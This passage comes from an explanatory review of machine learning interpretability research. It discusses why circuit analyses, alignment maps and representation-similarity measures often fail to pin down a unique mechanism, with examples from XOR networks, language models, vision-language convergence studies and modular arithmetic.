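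The two models also agreed with each other more often on these variants. In the non-Hispanic white group, they predicted the same direction for 81% of the fine-mapped variants near a gene's start, compared with about 60% of ordinary eQTLs in the same range. Both models were best at identifying fine-mapped variants in the African American group. Sun and colleagues caution that this may reflect more precise fine-mapping rather than better predictions, because people with African ancestry tend to inherit shorter blocks of variants together. Some of the groups contained very few variants.

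Bajwa and colleagues used fine-mapped variants, but fine-mapping can still pick the wrong variant, so the eQTL data may be wrong for some of the 16% of variants that all five copies seemed to get wrong. Errors in the data can't explain the 55% on which the copies contradicted each other, although a contradiction matters little if the variant has no real effect.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of linked variants. In a reporter assay, researchers put short pieces of DNA into cells and measure how changing a letter affects their activity. AlphaGenome's predictions of DNA accessibility correlated at 0.57 with the results of one set of these experiments. But as Huang and colleagues note, the short pieces lack their usual surroundings in the genome, so the same change may have a different effect in the assay. Editing the letter in its normal place in living cells would be a more direct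 test. Experimenters could start with variants for which two copies predict large effects in opposite directions, since each result would show that at least one copy was wrong.

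## A small network with many valid explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that the usual tests don't guarantee that an observer can establish exactly how a neural network computes its answers, even when the network has only six hidden neurons. This is despite the fact that an experimenter can see every connection in the network, change any neuron with a line of code, and rerun the same input as often as necessary.

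### Explaining a network that computes XOR

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Its explanations have two parts: an algorithm simple enough for people to understand, and a location for each step of the algorithm in the network. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1:

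XOR = (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

Another way is to check whether only A is 1 or only B is 1. A full explanation would specify which algorithm the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

Some researchers look for the location first. They search for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its neurons. The circuit error is

1 − (number of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network agree) / (number of inputs)

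Méloux and colleagues called a circuit perfect if it had zero error when they ran it without the rest of the network. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation was valid if some cut-off on the neuron's activation separated the gate's 1s from its 0s.

Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for an alignment map, a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Suppose a map assigns A OR B to one neuron. To test it, an experimenter runs the network on a source input, say A = 1 and B = 0, and records that neuron's activation. The experimenter then runs the network on a base input, say A = 0 and B = 0, but sets the neuron to the recorded value. In the algorithm, the same swap changes A OR B from 0 to 1 and leaves NOT (A AND B) at 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1. The map passes this test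 if the network's output also changes to 1.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs. In the algorithm, only five of the 16 swaps of A OR B change the output, so a neuron with no effect on the output would score 11/16, or 69%. Méloux and colleagues accepted only perfect scores.

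One XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. When Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm. ("Minimal" here excludes mappings that another perfect mapping already covers.)

### Why don't interventions settle it?

The search that starts with circuits makes little use of interventions. After removing the rest of the network, Méloux and colleagues checked interpretations only against activations that occur on ordinary inputs. In another XOR network, they listed all 24 valid interpretations of one circuit. The activation of one of its neurons falls as more inputs equal 1, so an observer can place the cut-off in two ways:

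| Inputs equal to 1 | Neuron's activation | Value with cut-off at −0.003 | Value with cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | highest | 1 | 1 |
| One | middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both | lowest | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes NOT (A AND B) with the lower cut-off and NOT (A OR B) with the higher one. A neighbouring neuron allows the same two readings, and the circuit computes XOR as long as the observer reads the two neurons differently.

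The two readings predict different results if an experimenter copies the neuron's activation from a run with A = 1 and B = 0 into a run with both inputs at 0. With the lower cut-off, the neuron still has the value 1, so the output should stay at 0. With the higher cut-off, the neuron's value falls from 1 to 0, so the output should change to 1. The result would refute at least one of the readings.

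Other interpretations in the list differ only on combinations of neuron values that never occur. When the first neuron computes NOT (A AND B) and its neighbour computes NOT (A OR B), the first is never 0 while the neighbour is 1. A later neuron that computes "first OR neighbour" therefore behaves like one that copies the first. The two DNA motifs that always occur together pose the same problem, except that here an experimenter could easily create the missing combination.

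Interchange interventions are experiments of this kind, and they also left more than one explanation. In the same network, four of 56 formulas for XOR had a total of 12 perfect mappings. Some of these explanations differ only in their labels. For example, swapping the labels 0 and 1 on two neurons turns NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B) into NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), which is the same calculation.

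But the mappings also differ in where they place A OR B. One places it in the first neuron of a layer, and another places it in the third. A swap at either neuron changes the output exactly as the algorithm predicts, so neither mapping is complete, because each leaves out a neuron that affects the output. Both pass because the test doesn't require an explanation to account for every neuron.

### Larger networks and more tasks

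The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median network with two neurons per hidden layer had 38 circuit interpretations and 8 perfect minimal mappings. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

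By contrast, the number of explanations per gate fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute more logic gates at once, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. They tested up to six gates and found no further significant fall beyond four. Networks trained to a much lower error still had many explanations, as did untrained networks that happened to compute a gate.

These networks are tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a large one. So Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. But this network also had a simple task, and its last layers were as narrow as those of the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues accept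 that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

Later work on language models has also found multiple circuits, though they may not be different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, some using common words and others using rare words. The circuits contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated the extraction with words of the same frequency. But connections found with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

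Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable circuits. They also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests correctly detected that the mechanisms differed. They are therefore less likely to have missed a difference in the copying task, although they did not look for differences within components. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* may not describe the general case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

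*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) follows up on a demonstration by the company Goodfire. A language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary, using three smaller models and similar two-step questions. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

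Overwriting all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, where a case is one model answering one question. In 17 of the 28, overwriting either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. Even so, pre-trained models don't always have one indispensable group of neurons.

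### Matching any network to any algorithm

The mappings in the XOR networks assign each variable to particular neurons. A network may instead spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers often use alignment maps that translate a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap one or more of these coordinates and translate the result back into activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if these maps can take any form, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

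- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

The XOR network shows roughly why this is true. Every input produces different activations, so A and B can be recovered from the activations in any layer. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute A OR B and write the result into one of the new coordinates, even if nothing in the network computes A OR B. The spare coordinates hold the rest of the information. After a swap, the map must translate the coordinates back into activations. The third assumption guarantees that some activations lead to the output the algorithm requires,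 so the map can do the algorithm's work itself by translating the coordinates into those activations.

Setting "A OR B" inside a network requires a map that determines which activations count as A OR B. If any map is allowed, no result can refute the algorithm. Sofia's circular rule had the same problem, since every causal model passed every test under it.

The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. The candidate algorithm first compared the inputs within each pair. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the match between the algorithm and the network became much worse in the third layer, but with flexible non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps reached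 over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks.

The results were more extreme in language models. After reading "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm checked the order of the names. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

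Two other results show the limits of such maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested a trained map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general step in the model's computation. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful check, although a map that passes could still be doing some of the computation itself. In the second result, another algorithm for the equality task, which begins by copying one of the inputs, never scored much above 50% with any map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were not flexible enough for it.

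Restricting the maps to linear ones largely avoids the problem. In the largest language model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task. But using only linear maps means assuming that networks encode variables linearly, an assumption that also limits linear probes. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix. Researchers may miss such variables if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. There is no agreed way to choose a level of flexibility in between.

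### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that explanations only need to help people predict and control a network. If an engineer can reliably change an answer using either of two circuits, it may not matter which one is "the" mechanism. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

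This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations agree about everything the engineer will do. The two readings of the XOR neuron agree on every ordinary input but not on a swap. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Position* to "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by their success on practical test tasks. Success on a test task is a guide to other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. The paper gives examples of practical successes that did not carry over, including edits to a model's knowledge that disappeared when someone rephrased the question.

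Stricter tests could also reduce the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, requires an explanation to account for all the network's states, and that current tests don't enforce this. If they did, an explanation could leave out a neuron only if that neuron were shown to make no difference. This would exclude both mappings that place A OR B in a single neuron, because each leaves out a neuron that matters. It might also restrict the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which store information about the input in spare coordinates. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help much, because it did not narrow the explanations to one in the XOR experiments, and a circuit is not obviously wrong because it has one more neuron than another.

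Real networks may also have fewer explanations because they perform so many tasks. The experiments with several logic gates support this, but the benefit stopped at four gates. The language models Yavuz studied were trained on a vast range of text, yet separate groups of neurons could change the same answer.

### Stating what a claim leaves open

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly what they have established instead of waiting for a unique explanation. Each claim should specify its estimand (the quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions used to measure it, and the alternatives that the evidence can't rule out.

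They apply the ladder of observation, intervention and counterfactuals to a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that they affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that this is the model's only refusal mechanism, or that it would work against a new way of tricking the model.

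A typical claim about Yavuz's experiment would be that 12 neurons in the language model Qwen3-1.7B "are the circuit" for the *Lion King* question. In the form that Joshi and colleagues recommend, it would become:

| Part of the claim | Revised version |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The change in the model's preference for "Scar" over "Simba" as its next word |
| Interventions | Overwriting the 12 neurons, at the end of the question, with their activations from a question whose answer is "Simba" |
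| Finding | The model answers "Simba" instead of "Scar" |
| Alternatives left open | As few as four of the neurons are enough, and neurons outside the 12 might have the same effect. The swap may work partly by disrupting the original answer, since activations from unrelated questions often weakened the right answer too |
| Scope | This model and this question. In general, the effects carried over to rephrased questions but were much weaker on different ones |

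Different types of intervention can give contradictory impressions. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model chose between two possible capitals of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, which seems to show that the neurons help the model recall the capital. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries made almost no difference. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular country.

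Joshi and colleagues had a language model classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, with some human checking, to see how often wording goes beyond evidence. About half (53.5%) could be read as stronger than the method allowed, for instance by calling a circuit "the circuit". The exact share is unreliable, since it ranged from 34% to 66% across seven language models given the same instructions. Joshi and colleagues stress that the share measures ambiguous wording and does not show that the findings are wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

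### Predictors built from human concepts

Some researchers avoid reverse-engineering by building predictors that use only human concepts. Such a predictor might judge a photograph by features like "smiling" and "high cheekbones" instead of its pixels. One way to explain its decisions is to ask how they would change if a feature were different. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim prove in *From Black-box to Causal-box* that the data and the predictor often can't determine the answer.

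In a version of one of their examples, a predictor rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. High cheekbones are visible in 60% of smiling faces and 30% of others, because smiling raises the cheeks. The predictor rates a smiling person with high cheekbones as attractive. Would it still have rated the person as attractive if they had not been smiling?

The answer depends on whether the cheekbones would still have looked high without the smile. How a person's cheekbones look with a smile may be unrelated to how they look without one, in which case the chance is 30%. Alternatively, everyone whose cheekbones look high without a smile may also have high cheekbones when smiling. Half of the people with high cheekbones when smiling would then keep them without the smile, so the chance is 50%. Both accounts fit the same photographs and ratings, and both predict the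 same average result if everyone stopped smiling. They differ only in their counterfactuals, like the two accounts of the aspirin trial.

Hwang and colleagues give a general rule for when all causal models that fit the data must agree on such a question. The predictor may use only the feature being changed and features that this change does not affect. The models must therefore agree on the question about smiling if the predictor uses smiling and gender, but not if it also uses cheekbones. Agreement is never guaranteed for a predictor that works from pixels, because every feature of the face affects the pixels.

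Leaving out downstream features usually makes a predictor less accurate. Hwang and colleagues tested this with images of coloured digits, in which the digit affected whether a bar appeared at the top. The predictor that used the digit, the colour and the bar was the most accurate, but estimates of how its output would change with a different digit were poor. Leaving out the bar made the estimates correct but the predictor less accurate. To decide which features to leave out, a developer needs to know which ones the changed feature affects, but doesn't need the whole causal graph.

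## Do separately trained models form the same representations?

If all capable networks represented the world in the same way, findings about one would apply to the others, and equally accurate networks might seem less likely to have incompatible causal models. Some researchers have proved when two networks' representations must match, and others have measured how well they match in practice.

### Why passive data leave the variables open

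Suppose a camera films a lamp that slides from side to side and varies in brightness. Position and brightness are latent variables, because the camera records only pixels that depend on them. We assume the two are independent and normally distributed, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. Nonlinear independent component analysis is the problem of recovering independent latent variables from observations that depend on them through an unknown nonlinear function.

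A network cannot identify position and brightness from pixels alone. If we plot each frame as a point, with position on one axis and brightness on the other, and rotate every point around the centre by 180° times its distance from the centre, straight lines twist into spirals. The overall distribution stays the same because it is equally dense in every direction. The two new coordinates are therefore also independent and normal, and a network that used them could fit the frames as well as one that used position and brightness. But if someone slides the lamp from 0.5 to 1 at average brightness, both of the network's variables change, from (0, 0.5) to (−1, 0), even though only the lamp's position has changed.

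*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* uses this spiral as a test case and notes that the problem has no unique solution without additional structure. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for methods that try to separate the factors behind unlabelled data.

Time can supply the missing structure. LeJEPA is a training method that rewards a network for giving similar representations to related inputs, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the representations normally distributed. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero assume that the latent variables are independent and normal, and that each changes between frames according to

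z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1. They prove that the best possible network then recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. A linear function of the latent variables has a correlation of ρ between neighbouring frames, while quadratic and cubic components have correlations of only ρ² and ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any curvature, including the spiral's, therefore makes neighbouring frames less similar. Two networks that both reached the optimum would have the same representations apart from a rotation or reflection. (The theorem about learning from a controller's logs, described earlier, adds actions to a similar setting.)

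A network whose loss is slightly above the minimum still has nearly the right representation. With two latent variables, ρ = 0.9 and representations of exactly the required variance, a network with a loss 4.5% above the minimum has a mean squared error of at most 0.11, compared with a total variance of 2.

The assumption of normality is much harder to relax. Klindt and his co-authors prove that among worlds with independent latent variables, stable distributions and additive noise, only normal latent variables give this guarantee. In the Reacher simulation, their network recovered the angles of an arm's two joints with an R² of up to 0.95 when the angles were normally distributed, but never above 0.5 when they came from a controller's movements. The researchers also accept that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the real world's latent variables are normal.

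### When equal predictions force equal representations

Another result requires no assumptions about the world's latent variables. It applies to language models and many classifiers, which give each possible label y a probability of

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all labels y′)

Here f(x) is the network's last representation of the input x, and g(y) is a vector that the network has learned for the label y. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens. Comparing any label with a fixed label y₀ gives

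log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If f(x) has M coordinates, M such equations determine f(x) from the probabilities, provided that none of the M vectors g(y) − g(y₀) is a linear combination of the others. Suppose another network, whose representation f′(x) also has M coordinates, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. Then the left-hand sides are equal for both networks, so f(x) = A f′(x), where the matrix A is the same for every input.

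This matrix is invertible only if the representations also vary in all M dimensions. The two requirements together form the diversity condition. A language model such as GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so the condition is easy to meet. The networks may have different designs, but the theorem covers only their last representations. It also requires the networks to assign exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained networks almost never do.

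### When predictions are only nearly equal

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the conclusion can fail completely when predictions differ slightly. The paper measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p′) over outcomes drawn from p. Standard training of classifiers and language models in effect minimises this divergence from the true distribution.

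Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, one model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.01% and "ship" 0.0001%. Another model swaps these two probabilities, and both assign "cat" nearly all the rest. The KL divergence between their predictions is less than 0.0005, although the probabilities of each unlikely label differ by a factor of 100. The equations above use the logarithms of the probabilities, so this gap can correspond to a large difference between the models' representations.

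The proof extends this idea to every label. In one model, the label vectors are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, and each input's representation lies close to the vector for its most likely label. The other model has the same vectors but assigns the labels to them in a different order, and each input's representation moves with its label. For a suitable reordering, no linear map turns one set of representations into the other. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident in the same answers, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the representations don't change. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if the representations are linear functions of each other, never rose above 0.001.

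They found a similar reordering in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each network had to represent an image by just two numbers. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships. After retraining, they lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations differed, with a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. Their predictions differed too, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave each class with few possible neighbours, so this kind of reordering may be less common in networks with more dimensions.

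To guarantee similar representations, a distance between models must be sensitive to differences in the probabilities they assign to unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues define such a distance from the variance of the differences between two models' log-probabilities, after rescaling. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of representation dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 means the representations are equivalent. With two dimensions, the bound is informative only for distances below 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55.

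Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the models' logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant for each input. A small logit distance also guarantees similar representations. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and even then

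(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then allow a squared logit distance of about 23,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

Developers usually train student networks by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to match the teacher's logits instead had representations more like the teacher's and preserved more of the concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. A student can therefore copy its teacher's predictions without copying the features that researchers found in the teacher.

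These results show what can happen, but training may still favour similar representations. In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of several widths, up to 20 of each, to classify points on a plane. The wider networks had more similar predictions and representations.

### Do larger models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that networks converge to a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. Matching each picture to its caption, they then calculated the average share of neighbours in common,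 called the mutual nearest-neighbour score, and found that it was higher for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares how the two networks represent the similarities between all pairs of inputs. For two unrelated representations with d dimensions and n inputs, the average CKA score is above zero and grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider networks tend to score higher on the same inputs. Deeper networks also have more chances of a high score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

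Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has a random partner, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that unrelated pairs exceed only 5% of the time becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = max((observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold), 0)

If the observed score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.17. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration had very different effects on different measures:

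| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with language ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | overall shape, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | which ten inputs are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

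### How much do the neighbours agree?

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) conclude that even the surviving agreement is coarse, with image and text models agreeing on broad categories but arranging the items within each category differently. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. For a photograph of a car in a much larger collection, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

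Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, respond that the score falls at least partly because the scale changes, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection. The score stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. This supports Koepke's description of what the models share, but it means the falling score is not evidence against the coarse agreement found earlier.

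How far the score fell also depended on which models Shi and colleagues compared. Each doubling of the collection cut the score by about 33% for a vision model paired with a language model, by 14% for two vision models, and by only about 1% for copies of the language model Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. If the representations were unrelated, each doubling would halve the score. Separately trained copies of one model can therefore agree in fine detail, at least on ordinary captions. Such agreement need not extend to the effects of small changes to the input, as the copies of Basenji2 showed.

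*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison mixed up two differences between its measures. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores distances. This measure links all the inputs into a single tree of the smallest total length and counts the links that two models' trees share. The score also rose with model size after calibration. Agreement weakened both locally and globally when shared links also had to be close in length. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 39%, the models kept 39% of their local score and 35% of their global one.

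The tree is less global than it seems, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind, so the tree score largely repeats the nearest-neighbour score.

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration has disproved global convergence. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and the calibration threshold depends on the layers where that level is highest. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of four model families. However, normalising the activations differently reversed the trends in both CKA and the nearest-neighbour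 score in one family. There is strong evidence for coarse agreement, but it is still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges as models get larger.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why an object might have the same neighbours in different models but at different distances. In their account, a network represents an object roughly as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the object's attributes. Different networks represent the same attributes but weight them differently. Two objects with many attributes in common are therefore close in every network, although the exact distances vary. In support, they found that lists of active features extracted from the networks often matched better than the original representations. The representations of language models and text-embedding models also matched better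 for common words than for rare ones, as we would expect if scarce data add noise.

### One algorithm or two?

The answer also depends on the level of description, as small networks trained on arithmetic show. These networks learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by n. With n = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that trained networks place the numbers around circles but can combine them in two ways.

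The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling gives 4. The midpoint of 1 and 9 lies in the direction of 11, and doubling gives 22, or 10 on the clock face. Half of 1 + 9 is 5, directly opposite 11, so the network has to treat opposite directions alike. It can do this with absolute values, which are easier for ordinary neurons to compute than products. The method fails if the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, but this cannot happen when n is odd.

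McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency and is active only for some of the possible answers. The score for a candidate answer k is roughly

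the sum of cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n) over the network's frequencies f

The waves all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel at wrong ones. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from the rest. They found that the number of frequencies grows at roughly this rate in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

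Both descriptions can be correct, just as a causal model with an extra intermediate variable can be compatible with a coarser one. But the coarse description leaves out differences that an experimenter could produce by changing values inside the network. If someone doubles the length of the vector for 1 while the network computes 1 + 3, an ideal clock network still outputs 4, because multiplying the coordinates stretches the result without turning it. In an ideal pizza network with one circle, the midpoint shifts towards 1 and points at about 1.6, so the network outputs 3. Someone who knew only the shared algorithm could not predict which output the change would produce.

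### Same neighbours, different causes

Models whose representations match perfectly can still disagree about the effects of an intervention. Suppose the three forecasters who explained the survey of exercise, sleep and mood by a chain, a fork and a reverse chain each represent a person by the chances that the person exercises, sleeps well and is in a good mood, given whatever answers are known. All three calculate the same chances, so their representations are identical and get perfect scores on both CKA and the nearest-neighbour measure. But the forecasters still disagree about what would happen if a programme made everyone exercise.

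Distance alone doesn't show which of two things causes the other, because it is the same in both directions. So even full convergence to a shared statistical model of reality would not guarantee a shared causal model if that statistical model describes only passive observation.

Matching representations can also differ in how easy they are to intervene on. Rotating the lamp's position and brightness by 45° gives two mixtures, one based on their sum and the other on their difference. CKA ignores rotations, so it would count the two representations as identical. A planner that accounts for the rotation can work equally well with either. But *DSReg* (2026) points out that many controllers and monitors act through a few variables at a time. Changing just one mixture would alter both the lamp's position and its brightness. The paper proposes a training method that recovers the individual variables,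 up to their order and sign.

Two representations can also match on one distribution of inputs and differ on another, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns. A researcher could therefore expose a causal disagreement by telling the three forecasters that a programme had made a group of people exercise. The forecaster who believes in the chain would represent each person as (1, 0.8, 0.68), and the other two would use (1, 0.5, 0.5).

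## Do accurate models use human concepts?

Even if all capable models came to represent the world in the same way, they might not represent it as people do. People often assume that a model that predicts the world as well as they do must also divide it into the same categories, such as animals, tools and illnesses. This assumption matters for comparing causal models, because nobody can test two models on the same intervention without translating the variables of one into those of the other.

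### When translation is guaranteed

The best argument for the assumption is in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign exactly the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with their own latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever his is.

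The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if the observations are independent once its value is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ)

It satisfies redundancy if either observation alone is enough to work out its value:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias is a mediator, because anyone who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing more about the second run from the first. It is also nearly redundant, because either run reveals it to within about three percentage points. A full record of the first run is also a mediator, but it is not nearly redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second run. The side that came up more often is nearly redundant, since it is usually the same in both runs. But it is not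 a mediator, because even if we know that heads came up more often in the first run, the margin still helps to predict the second.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediator determines any redundant variable. If Bob's mediator did not determine a redundant variable, each observation would still reveal that variable's value. The two observations would then still depend on each other given Bob's variable, so it would not be a mediator.

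The theorem also holds approximately. If every bias is equally likely, someone who has seen one run of 1,000 flips has 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average about which side won the other run, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average about the winning side. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

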